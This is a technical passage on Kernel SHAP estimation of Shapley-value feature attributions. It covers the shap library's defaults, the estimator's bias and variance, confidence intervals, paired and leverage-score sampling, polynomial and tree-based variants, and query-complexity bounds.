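With 30 features, there are 60 coalitions of size 1 or 29. Random drawing would spend about 550 of the 2,108 draws on them, so the library includes each of them once. This leaves 2,048 coalitions. Sizes 2 and 28 have 870 coalitions but would receive only about 375 of the remaining draws, so the library samples from there on. The 60 enumerated coalitions keep their exact share of the total kernel weight, 26%, and the sampled ones divide the other 74%. (The library also adds the complement of each coalition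 it draws, a technique that the next section covers.)

If the budget is larger than the number of coalitions, the algorithm enumerates all $2^d - 2$ coalitions other than the empty and full ones (*RelShap*, 2026). With the default budget, this happens for up to 11 features, which have 2,046 such coalitions against a budget of 2,070. The SHAP developers accordingly call the estimator exact for small numbers of features in a notebook that compares it with a brute-force version.

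Exact values also require turning off feature selection, which is separate from sampling. Before the final regression, the library can use a lasso (a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients) to select a few important features. It then fits the final regression to those features alone, without the penalty, and gives the others an attribution of zero. Since version 0.47.0, it has kept 10 features by default.

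For a model with 30 features, at least 20 attributions are therefore zero by default, even if those features affect the prediction. The remaining attributions change too, because they must add up to the full difference. For example, if each of twelve features adds 1 to every coalition it joins, their Shapley values are all 1. The default would give two of them 0 and the other ten about 1.2 each, which violates symmetry.

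With few coalitions and many features, the estimates of small attributions are mostly noise, so keeping only the top ten features and setting the other attributions to zero can reduce the total error. But a zero then means only that the feature was not among the top ten. According to Seldon's guide, setting `l1_reg` to 0 or False disables the selection.

The default has also changed, so the same code can give different explanations under different versions. The earlier setting, "auto", selected features only when the library evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions. The documentation lists no such exception for the current default, so a model with 11 features would lose one attribution even when the library evaluates every coalition. A tutorial by Contextual AI, a toolkit for explaining models, shows a warning from an old version of shap that the default would change in version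 0.29.

The same tutorial shows another warning, which the library printed when the user supplied 891 background rows. It suggested summarising them with k-means, which groups similar rows into $K$ clusters. Each cluster contributes one representative row, weighted by the cluster's size. For a 30-feature model with the default budget, 891 rows would require about 1.9 million calls per prediction, whereas 10 clusters would require about 21,000. The documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and k-means or a single reference row for larger ones.

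Using a smaller background set changes the value function, whereas sampling fewer coalitions does not. Unless the model is linear, its average output for 891 people generally differs from its weighted average output for 10 representative ones. Sampling more coalitions cannot correct this difference, because the estimates converge to the Shapley values of the changed value function.

### Bias and variance

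How far a sampled estimate is likely to be from the Shapley values is harder to establish than the simplicity of the algorithm suggests. Covert and Lee examined the version without enumeration or feature selection. It replaces the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ in the exact solution with their sample averages:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k z_k^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\bigl(v(z_k) - v(\emptyset)\bigr)$$

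Here $z_k$ is the $k$th sampled coalition. As $m$ grows, $\hat A$ approaches $A$ and $\hat b$ approaches $b$, so the estimates approach the Shapley values, which means the estimator is *consistent*.

An *unbiased* estimator would also have to be right on average at every sample size. $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are each unbiased, but the solution multiplies the inverse of $\hat A$ by $\hat b$, and both come from the same samples. The expectation of such a product does not generally equal the product of the expectations, and Covert and Lee could not derive the solution's expectation.

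Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) show in *Shapley Values* that the Kernel SHAP estimator is not unbiased. With any limited number of model calls, the sampled coalitions may not determine all the coefficients, for example if every draw is the same coalition. The regression then has no unique solution, so the expected estimate is undefined. Such samples are extremely unlikely when the budget is thousands of calls. The result doesn't establish how far off the estimates are on average when the regression does have a unique solution.

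**An unbiased version.** Covert and Lee avoid the difficulty by noting that only $b$ depends on the model. If we use the exact $A$ and estimate only $b$, the solution is linear in the estimate, so the result is unbiased. With the formula from the previous section, it is

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\Delta}{d} + \frac{1}{\delta}\Bigl(\tilde b_i - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\tilde b_j\Bigr), \qquad \tilde b_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_{ki}\,v(z_k) - \frac{1}{2}v(\emptyset)$$

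where $z_{ki}$ is 1 if the $k$th coalition contains feature $i$, and $\Delta$ and $\delta$ have the same meaning as before. The three draws from the quiz game now give A, B and C shares of 5.33, −0.67 and 0.33.

Using the exact $A$ makes the estimate much worse, although one might expect it to help. Consider a model with ten features that returns 0.8 for every input. All the Shapley values are zero, and the ordinary regression gives zeros as soon as the sample determines the coefficients, because every coalition value equals $v(\emptyset)$. In the unbiased version, a feature's attribution depends on how often it was drawn. If a feature appears in 55 of 100 coalitions and the average feature appears in 50, its attribution is $0.8 \times 0.05/\delta$. With $\delta \approx 0.177$, that is 0.23 instead of the correct value of 0.

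In the ordinary version, $\hat A$ contains the same accidental frequencies as $\hat b$, so they cancel. This happens in any game where each feature adds a fixed amount, and Mayer and Wüthrich note that the ordinary estimates for such a game are exact once the coefficients are determined. The ordinary version's error therefore comes only from the part of the game that a linear model cannot fit, while the unbiased version also has error from the linear part.

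Covert and Lee compared the two versions by using each to explain the same prediction from census income data 250 times. They measured the mean squared error against true values computed with a very large sample, and split it into variance and squared bias. Nearly all of the error in both versions was variance. The ordinary version had much less variance and virtually no bias.

They repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 256 sampled coalitions and 100 runs per prediction:

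| Dataset | Exact $A$: squared bias | Exact $A$: variance | Sampled $\hat A$: squared bias | Sampled $\hat A$: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

The provably unbiased version has the larger measured bias. Covert and Lee attribute this to estimation error, and the results support this explanation. The average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of a single run, and the unbiased version's measured squared bias is almost exactly that size in each row.

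The zeros in the table are rounded, so the squared bias of the ordinary version could be as large as 0.00005. That would be about 7% of the variance for the census data and a quarter for the German credit data. Even then, the ordinary version would be far more accurate. On four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same mean squared error. Covert and Lee recommend the ordinary version, and use the unbiased one mainly because its variance is easy to analyse.

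### Confidence intervals and when to stop

If nearly all the error is variance, a user can estimate it without knowing the true values. For the unbiased version, this requires only the covariance of the terms that are averaged in $\tilde b$. For the ordinary version, Covert and Lee divide the draws into blocks of $r$ coalitions and fit a separate regression to each block. They then scale the covariance of the block estimates down to the full sample:

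$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_m) \approx \frac{r}{m}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_r)$$

The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard deviations $\sigma_i$ of the attributions, and $\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\sigma_i$ is an approximate 95% confidence interval. The blocks consist of coalition values that the model has already computed, so the intervals require no extra model calls. But each block must be large enough to determine all the coefficients.

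The scaling assumes that the variance falls in proportion to $1/m$. Covert and Lee could not prove this for the ordinary version, but found that the variance times the number of samples stayed roughly constant on three datasets. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it for large samples. They showed that the estimates approach a normal distribution around the Shapley values, and derived its covariance. To write it down, they use the constraint to eliminate the last coefficient. Let $X$ be the vector with entries $Z_i - Z_d$ for the first $d-1$ features, and let $e$ be the error of the exact fit on coalition $Z$. The covariance of the first $d-1$ estimates is then approximately

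$$\frac{1}{m}\,J^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^2 X X^\top\bigr]\,J^{-1}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[X X^\top\bigr]$$

The squared errors in the middle quantify the earlier point that the estimate needs more coalitions the worse a linear model fits the game. Users can estimate both expectations from the sampled coalitions, which would give them standard deviations without dividing the sample into blocks.

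Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a game with four players, repeating the estimation 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The predicted standard deviations matched the observed ones well, even at the smallest size of 256 draws. But this game has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 256 draws sample each one about 18 times on average. With 30 features, the default budget covers about two coalitions in a million. The check supports the theory but is weak evidence that the intervals are accurate at realistic budgets.

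**The stopping rule.** Covert and Lee propose drawing coalitions until the largest standard deviation is less than a fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions:

$$\max_i \sigma_i < t\,\bigl(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

They suggest $t = 0.01$ as an example. Because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the sample size, an early estimate is enough to forecast the total number of samples $\hat M$:

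$$\hat M = m\left(\frac{\max_i \sigma_i}{t\,(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i)}\right)^2$$

Suppose we draw 512 coalitions in 16 blocks of 32. The attributions range from −0.10 to 0.30, and the most uncertain one has a standard deviation of 0.048 across the blocks. Its standard deviation for the full sample is $0.048 \times \sqrt{32/512} = 0.012$, which is 3% of the range of 0.40. To reach the target of 1%, the standard deviation has to fall by a factor of three, which takes nine times as many coalitions, or 4,608 in total. With 100 background rows, the remaining 4,096 coalitions require 409,600 model calls. A target of 2% would require only 1,152 coalitions in total.

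Such a forecast is rough because it is proportional to an estimated variance, and a variance estimated from 16 blocks is typically off by about a third. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated. One likely reason for the early overestimates is that the formula uses the largest of several noisy standard deviations, which tends to overstate the true maximum.

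The rule can also stop before small attributions are reliable. In the example, it stops when the largest standard deviation is about 0.004, so an estimated attribution of 0.005 could easily have the wrong sign. If all the features have the same Shapley value, the range of the estimates shrinks as fast as their standard deviations, so the rule may never be satisfied. The confidence intervals cover only the error from sampling coalitions, not the effect of choosing different background rows or another value function.

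The shap library's Kernel SHAP function returns the estimated values but no standard deviations. The R package kernelshap, described in *Kernel SHAP* (Mayer, 2025), implements Covert and Lee's iterative sampling and stopping rule.

### Sampling without replacement

All these variance formulas assume that draws are independent, so the same coalition can come up repeatedly. This becomes a problem when the budget is a large share of all coalitions. Once every coalition has been evaluated, the Shapley values are known exactly and the true variance is zero, but the formulas still give a positive number. New coalitions also become harder to draw, especially those of middle sizes, which have low weights.

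*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) borrows a solution from survey statistics, where researchers draw samples from a finite population. The method treats each coalition size as a separate group. To decide how many coalitions to take from each group, Aanes considers drawing them one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights of those not yet drawn. The number drawn from each group then follows Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution, and Aanes uses its rounded expected values. Within each group, the method picks that many different coalitions at random.

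The regression has to correct for the coalitions left out. If the method samples 15 of the 45 coalitions of size 2, each has a one-in-three chance of inclusion, so Aanes divides the kernel weight of each sampled coalition by 1/3. This triples the weight, which makes up for the two coalitions left out for every one sampled.

To estimate the variance, Aanes introduces the *Symmetric bootstrap*. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data already collected and measures how much the estimates vary. In this version, each sampled coalition appears zero, one or two times in a resample. If the method has sampled $n_s$ of the $N_s$ coalitions of a given size, each resample randomly drops $\tfrac{1}{2}n_s(1 - n_s/N_s)$ of those sampled and duplicates the same number of others. With 20 of 40 coalitions sampled, it drops 5, duplicates 5 and keeps one copy of the other 10. With all 40 sampled, it changes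 nothing, so the estimated variance is correctly zero.

Aanes tested the method on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization, using 300 repetitions to establish the true standard deviations. In a small study with 5 features and 14 sampled coalitions, the Symmetric bootstrap sometimes slightly underestimated the standard deviations. An existing alternative, the Doubled half bootstrap, did poorly. On average, about 50 of its 300 resamples gave a regression without a unique solution, compared with 16 for the Symmetric bootstrap.

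In a larger study with 16 features and 400 sampled coalitions, the two bootstraps gave indistinguishable estimates that were close to the true values. The bootstrap in shapr, an R package that estimates conditional Shapley values, understated the standard deviation for most features.

The attributions were about as accurate as those from shapr, which samples with replacement, so the benefit was in the error estimates. The evidence for this benefit is narrow, because both studies used the same dataset and the small one explained a linear model. The larger study sampled only 0.6% of the coalitions. At that rate, most of the middle-sized coalitions are unlikely to be drawn twice, so sampling them with or without replacement makes little difference.

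## Which changes to the sampling and the regression make the estimate more accurate?

Kernel SHAP's sampling error comes from the part of the game that a linear model cannot fit. We can reduce this error without evaluating more coalitions by choosing the coalitions differently or by using a model that fits the game more closely.

### Evaluating coalitions in pairs

The simplest change is *paired sampling*. Whenever the algorithm draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains the features that the coalition lacks. In the quiz game, where the true shares are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, the three draws in the previous section (A alone, B alone, and A with C) gave estimates of 5, 2 and −2. B alone and A with C are already complements. If we add B with C, the complement of A alone, the regression recovers the true shares exactly.

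Mayer and Wüthrich show why. With pairs, the regression in effect replaces $v(S)$ with

$$\bar v(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr]$$

This is the average of what $S$ adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. A adds 5 dollars if he joins first and 1 dollar if he joins last, so his average is 3 dollars.

Some games consist only of individual effects and interactions between pairs of features. In such a game, an interaction between two members of $S$ counts in both halves of the formula. An interaction between a member and a non-member counts only in the second half, so it enters the average at half its size. Each feature therefore adds its own effect plus half of each of its interactions to every coalition it joins. This makes $\bar v$ additive, so a linear model fits it perfectly. Mayer and Wüthrich prove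 that paired Kernel SHAP returns the exact Shapley values of such a game once the sample determines the coefficients. For 30 features, 29 suitable coalitions and their complements are enough, which takes 58 evaluations. If two such samples give different answers, the game must have interactions among three or more features.

With larger interactions, the estimates are no longer exact. If a three-player game has a value of 1 when all the players are present and 0 otherwise, each player's Shapley value is 1/3. Sampling only the coalitions {1} and {2} and their complements gives estimates of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A larger interaction can also make the estimates for features outside it less accurate. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples, two of five features interact only with each other, while the other three have a more complicated joint effect. With 100 random pairs, the estimate for one of the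 two was −0.859 instead of −0.815. Five features have only 15 different pairs of complements, so the sample almost certainly included nearly all of them. The error arose mainly because some pairs were drawn more often than their kernel weights imply.

**When pairing is worth its cost.** Each pair uses two evaluations, so a budget of $m$ allows only $m/2$ independent draws. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a sample of pairs has at most the large-sample variance of an equal number of single draws, but this comparison gives the pairs twice as many evaluations. Their formulas also imply a comparison at equal cost. Let $e(S)$ be the error of the exact linear fit on coalition $S$, and split it into a part that is the same for $S$ and its complement and a part that has opposite signs:

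$$e_+(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[e(S) + e(N \setminus S)\bigr], \qquad e_-(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[e(S) - e(N \setminus S)\bigr]$$

Without pairing, the variance depends on $e_+^2 + e_-^2$. With pairing, it depends on $2e_-^2$, because the shared part $e_+$ cancels and pairing halves the number of independent draws. Pairing therefore helps when complements mostly have similar errors. In the quiz game, complements have identical errors. The fit is 2 dollars too low for both A alone and B with C, so the whole error cancels. In the game that needs all three players, $e_+$ is −1/2 and $|e_-|$ is 1/6, so pairing reduces the variance to a fifth for the same number of coalitions evaluated.

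Covert and Lee proposed pairing for Kernel SHAP in 2021 and analysed it for their unbiased version, which estimates only the vector $b$. For the same number of evaluations $m$, the covariance of the attributions falls by

$$\frac{1}{m}\,C\,G_v\,C^\top, \qquad G_v = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(Z\,v(Z),\ (\mathbf{1}-Z)\,v(\mathbf{1}-Z)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is a fixed matrix that converts errors in $b$ into errors in the attributions. If $G_v$ is positive semi-definite, meaning that $x^\top G_v x$ is never negative for any vector $x$, then pairing cannot increase the variance of any attribution. Covert and Lee note that $G_v$ may not be positive semi-definite for some games. They prove only that its diagonal entries are never negative, which means that pairing doesn't increase the variance of any single entry of $b$. But attributions depend on differences between those entries, so this result doesn't rule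 out an increase in the variance of the attributions.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give an exact condition for when pairing reduces the total squared error of the unbiased version. The product $v(S)\,v(N \setminus S)$ must be positive on average, or negative by no more than a small margin. A model that outputs probabilities always satisfies this condition. But if $v(N \setminus S) = -v(S)$ for every coalition, the second evaluation in each pair adds no information, and the expected squared error doubles. In their experiments, pairing made some estimates worse for games whose values change sign, as the condition predicts.

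Pairing can improve the unbiased version more than the ordinary regression. For the model that always returns 0.8, pairing removes the unbiased version's error, because every feature then appears in exactly half the coalitions. The ordinary regression has no such error even without pairing.

For the ordinary regression, *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) gives a more general explanation that holds for every game. It proves that paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same attributions as a larger regression, which is fitted to the same coalitions but also has a term for every pair of features. The theorem assumes that the sample determines all the coefficients of the larger regression. With 30 features, there are 465 of these, 30 for single features and 435 for pairs. Paired Kernel SHAP gets the benefit of the pair terms while fitting only 30 coefficients, and it still works with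 samples too small for the larger regression.

### Drawing every coalition size equally often

Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression, but a data point with a large weight doesn't necessarily have a strong effect on the fit. Statisticians measure this effect with the *leverage score*, which also takes into account how unusual the point is. If $x_j$ is row $j$ of the weighted data matrix $X$, its leverage score is $x_j(X^\top X)^{+}x_j^\top$, where the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse. Calculating the scores directly would require a matrix with about $2^d$ rows. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found a formula that avoids this and called the resulting method Leverage SHAP.

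They first use the constraint on the sum of the attributions to turn the problem into an ordinary regression, which subtracts $s/d$ from every entry in the row of a coalition of size $s$. The squared length of the row is then $s(d-s)/d$ before weighting. Because the kernel treats all features alike, the leverage score is proportional to this length times the kernel weight. The factor $s(d-s)$ cancels, and the score is

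$$\ell(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}$$

There are $\binom{d}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, so each size has a total score of 1. To sample by leverage, we therefore pick a size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$ and then pick a random coalition of that size. With ten features, the two methods divide their draws as follows:

| Coalition sizes | Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 39.3% | 22.2% |
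| 2 and 8 | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| 3 and 7 | 16.8% | 22.2% |
| 4 and 6 | 14.7% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 11.1% |

The difference grows with the number of features. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP still makes 19.5% of its draws from the two extreme sizes, compared with 2.0% for Leverage SHAP.

The new sampling probabilities include only part of the kernel, so the regression must weight each squared error by $1/(s(d-s))$, up to a constant.

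Leverage SHAP also samples in pairs and without replacement. It includes each pair of complements independently, with a probability proportional to the leverage score and capped at 1, and sets the constant of proportionality so that the expected number of evaluations matches the budget. With 30 features and a budget of 2,108, it includes all 60 coalitions of sizes 1 and 29 and about 76 of each remaining size. The shap library also includes those 60, but then makes about 187 draws from size 2 and only 47 from size 15.

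**What the guarantee covers.** Let $R(\hat\phi)$ be the kernel-weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions, including those outside the sample, when the linear model has coefficients $\hat\phi$. The true Shapley values $\phi$ minimise $R$. Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$R(\hat\phi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,R(\phi)$$

if the expected number of evaluations is on the order of $d\log(d/p) + d/(\varepsilon p)$. The budget thus has to grow only slightly faster than the number of features. But the theorem bounds how well the estimated coefficients fit the game, and its consequence for the attributions depends on the game. Their corollary is

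$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the part of the game that the best linear fit misses divided by the part it explains, both as weighted sums of squares after the adjustment for the constraint.

In the quiz game, $R$ is 16/3 for the true shares and 32/3 for the poor estimate of 5, 2 and −2. That is twice as large, so $\varepsilon = 1$. The best linear fit leaves more unexplained than it explains, with $\gamma \approx 1.71$. The corollary bounds the squared error at 22.3, and the actual squared error is $2^2 + 0^2 + 2^2 = 8$.

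A guarantee of this kind covers all the attributions together, so a small attribution can still have the wrong sign. It also leaves constants unspecified, so a user cannot calculate the required budget from it. The proof does not strictly cover the released software, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds for the software but have not proved it.

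In experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the shap library's Kernel SHAP on average. Both methods used pairs, so this improvement was in addition to the gain from pairing, which reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

### Adding interactions to the regression

PolySHAP replaces the linear model with a polynomial in the variables that record which features are present. An analyst chooses a set $\mathcal{I}$ of interactions, each a group $T$ of two or more features. The model predicts $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ as the sum of the coefficients $\beta_T$ of all the single features and chosen groups that lie entirely within $S$. As in Kernel SHAP, all the coefficients must sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

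To obtain the Shapley values, we split each interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{I}:\, i \in T} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

Suppose we add only the interaction between A and B to the regression for the quiz game. The three draws that led to wrong Kernel SHAP estimates now give coefficients of 5 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C and −4 for A and B together. Splitting the −4 equally between A and B gives 3, 2 and 0, the exact Shapley values, without additional evaluations. However, we chose the right interaction because we already knew the game.

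Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if the regression uses every coalition with the kernel's weights, the formula returns the exact Shapley values for any set of interactions $\mathcal{I}$, even if the polynomial fits the game poorly. This holds because the linear model is a special case of the polynomial. Fitting a linear model to the polynomial's predictions therefore gives the same coefficients as fitting it directly to the game, and those coefficients are the Shapley values. The choice of interactions thus affects only the error from sampling. An earlier polynomial method, $k_{\text{ADD}}$-SHAP, has the same property. Its developers proved this for interactions of up to two and up to three features, and Fumagalli and colleagues extended the proof to any size.

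The limit on this approach is the number of coefficients:

| Largest interaction | 10 features | 30 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kernel SHAP) | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Pairs | 55 | 465 | 5,050 |
| Groups of three | 175 | 4,525 | 166,750 |
| Groups of four | 385 | 31,930 | 4,087,975 |

The sample must contain more coalitions than there are coefficients. With 30 features, the shap library's default budget of 2,108 coalitions is enough for all the pairs but less than half of what all the groups of three require. The guarantee for leverage sampling also holds, with the number of coefficients in place of $d$. A larger polynomial is therefore worth using only if it reduces the unexplained part of the game by more than it raises the number of evaluations required. The time to solve the regression also grows at least with the square of the number of coefficients, although model calls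 usually take longer.

Since paired sampling already accounts for all pairs of features, PolySHAP improves on paired Kernel SHAP only when it includes groups of three. Fumagalli and colleagues also found that adding every group of four to a model that already had every group of three did not change the estimates under paired sampling. They conjecture that this pattern continues for larger groups.

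If the budget does not allow every group of three features, an analyst can include some of them. This improved the estimates in games with few features. In games with 60 or more features, the budget covered only a small fraction of the groups, and the gains were modest. Fumagalli and colleagues leave predicting which interactions matter to future work.

### Fitting trees to the sampled coalitions

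A collection of decision trees can represent large interactions without a separate coefficient for each possible one. R. Teal Witter, Yurong Liu and Christopher Musco used this in their 2025 method, RegressionMSR, which fits trees that predict a coalition's value from the list of features present. These trees are a *surrogate* for the game, separate from the model whose prediction we want to explain. Their Shapley values are quick to compute exactly, with algorithms the next sections cover.

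Those values would be wrong wherever the trees misrepresent the game, and more sampling need not remove the error. RegressionMSR therefore adds a correction. If $h(S)$ is the surrogate's prediction, then the Shapley values of $v$ are those of $h$ plus those of the difference $v - h$, because Shapley values are additive across games. The method computes the values of $h$ exactly and estimates the rest from the sampled coalitions:

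$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(h) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\rho_i(S_k)}{q(S_k)}\bigl[v(S_k) - h(S_k)\bigr]$$

Here $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, and $\rho_i(S)$ is the coefficient of $v(S)$ in Shapley's formula for feature $i$, which is positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative otherwise. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, so named because every sampled coalition contributes to every feature's estimate.

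For the quiz game, a tree with a single split might predict 5 dollars if A is present and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley values are 5, 0 and 0. The tree is wrong only for B alone and for B with C, where it predicts 0 instead of 4. Subtracting the tree's predictions from the game's payouts leaves a difference whose Shapley values are −2, 2 and 0. Adding these to the tree's Shapley values gives the correct 3, 2 and 0. If the correction were estimated from a sample of coalitions, it would be noisy, and larger errors in the tree would make it noisier.

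The correction can also be biased if the method measures the surrogate's errors on the same coalitions used to fit the trees, since the trees fit those coalitions better than others. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias in its own estimator with *cross-fitting*, which measures the error on each coalition with a surrogate fitted to other coalitions.

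In Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison, RegressionMSR was the only other method that performed about as well as PolySHAP. But the models they explained for the tabular datasets were collections of trees, which favours RegressionMSR's tree surrogate. On one synthetic game with 60 players, where the surrogate trees fitted poorly, RegressionMSR did badly. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well RegressionMSR explains other models, such as a neural network trained on tabular data.

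ProxySPEX, which Landon Butler and colleagues published in 2025, also fits trees to the sampled coalitions but then rewrites them as a Fourier series. Each term belongs to a group of features. It equals its coefficient when an even number of the group's members are present, and −1 times its coefficient when an odd number are. The coefficients can give several kinds of attribution, including Shapley values. A term for an odd-sized group adds −2 times its coefficient to the Shapley values, split equally among the group's members. A term for an even-sized group adds nothing, because it has the same value when all the features are present as when none are.

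Paired sampling improves accuracy partly because even-sized terms have the same value for a coalition and its complement. Pairing the two cancels these terms, which add noise to the estimates but have no effect on the Shapley values.

Fumagalli and colleagues reported that ProxySPEX was more accurate than Kernel SHAP with budgets below $5d$ coalitions (150 for 30 features) and about equally accurate with larger budgets.

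### How many evaluations are enough?

Leverage SHAP's guarantee is relative to how well a linear model fits. Li and colleagues instead ask how many evaluations guarantee a given absolute accuracy for every game whose values lie between $-C$ and $C$. This number is the method's *query complexity*. They analyse the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP. If $q_s$ is the probability of drawing size $s$, the total error $\|\hat\phi - \phi\|$ is less than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-p$ after

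$$\frac{4\,d\,C^2 D}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{p} \quad\text{evaluations, where}\quad D = \sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{q_s\,s(d-s)}$$

The choice of coalition sizes affects the bound only through $D$. This quantity is exactly the same for the kernel's probabilities and the uniform probabilities of leverage sampling, and it grows like $2\ln d$. Both methods therefore need on the order of $d\log d$ evaluations, so leverage sampling has no asymptotic advantage by this criterion.

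Li and colleagues' bound for leverage sampling is nine times larger than their bound for the kernel. The difference arises because the leverage version they analyse subtracts $s/d$ times the total $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ from each coalition value, and the result can be as large as $3C$. The larger bound therefore does not show that leverage sampling is worse.

The probabilities that minimise $D$ are proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, and so to the geometric mean of the probabilities used by the kernel and by leverage sampling. With ten features, 30% of the draws are of size 1 or 9, compared with 39% for the kernel and 22% for leverage sampling. Tyler Chen and colleagues proposed this distribution in 2025, and Li and colleagues prove that it removes the factor $\log d$. The bound falls by only 4% for 10 features, but by 11% for 30 and 21% for 100.

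Such worst-case bounds also require far more coalitions than people sample in practice. For a model with 30 features and outputs between −1 and 1, keeping the total error below 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 339,000 coalitions with the kernel's probabilities and 301,000 with the optimal ones. The optimal distribution is optimal only for games with bounded values. Chen and colleagues constructed a game whose values grow with $d$, on which this distribution does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

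Adalina, a method from Li and colleagues, adds to the optimal distribution by subtracting the average of the sampled values from each one, which reduces the variance without changing the Shapley values. It uses memory proportional only to $d$. In their experiments, however, its estimates of Shapley values were sometimes much less accurate than those of an unbiased Kernel SHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to coalition size.

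Li and colleagues' bound doesn't contradict the experiments in which leverage sampling did better, because those used the ordinary regression. Liu and colleagues connect the two cases. They show that the main part of the error has the same form for all these estimators and depends only on the sampling probabilities and a surrogate. For the unbiased version the surrogate is zero, for Kernel SHAP it is the best linear fit, and for PolySHAP it is the best polynomial. For Kernel SHAP and PolySHAP without pairing, their result becomes

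$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \approx \frac{d}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{r_s}{q_s\,s(d-s)}$$

where $r_s$ is the surrogate's mean squared error on coalitions of size $s$. They prove that the approximation is good once $m$ exceeds $d$ times some power of $\log d$, so it does not require anything close to $2^d$ evaluations.

By the formula, leverage sampling helps when $r_s$ is larger for mid-sized coalitions, which it draws more often. This tends to be the case because Kernel SHAP's linear fit is exact for the empty and full coalitions, so its errors tend to be smaller near those sizes. If $r_s$ were the same for every size, the kernel and uniform probabilities would give the same error, as in the worst-case bound.

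With paired sampling, the same calculation applies to the part of the error that changes sign between a coalition and its complement. If every group of three features interacts equally, leverage sampling's mean squared error is 6% higher than kernel sampling's with 10 features, but 15% lower with 30 and 33% lower with 100. For other games, the difference depends on which coalition sizes the linear model fits badly, which a user doesn't know in advance.

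Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, uses a pilot sample to choose its sampling probabilities. It fits a surrogate to the pilot coalitions, gives higher probabilities to coalitions where the surrogate is likely to be wrong, and then draws a new sample for the estimate. In their experiments, EASE had a lower mean squared error than existing methods with the same number of evaluations.

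## How much more sample-efficient is Kernel SHAP than averaging over feature orderings?

*Permutation sampling*, the older alternative to Kernel SHAP, draws random orderings of the features and averages each feature's marginal contributions over them. Lundberg and Lee claimed that Kernel SHAP needs fewer model evaluations for similar accuracy, because it estimates all the attributions jointly. Later benchmarks support this for models with few features, where Kernel SHAP's mean squared error can be about 30 times lower for the same number of evaluations. With 60 or more features, the advantage shrinks to a factor of less than two, and it can disappear without paired sampling.

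### The 2017 experiment

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with averaging over feature orderings on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 of 100. For each tree, they explained a single input and plotted the estimate for one feature as the number of model evaluations grew. They repeated the estimation 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range. They concluded that Kernel SHAP was more accurate with fewer evaluations, but they gave no speed-up factor.

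The plotted version of Kernel SHAP used a *debiased lasso*, which corrects for the way the lasso's penalty shrinks the coefficients. A lasso works best when most of the true coefficients are zero, as they are for the second tree, where 97 of the 100 features have no effect. An ordinary regression would need at least 99 different coalitions to determine the coefficients. Lundberg and Lee say that the gain is largest with a penalty, but the plot has no curve for the regression without one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the joint regression and how much from the lasso.

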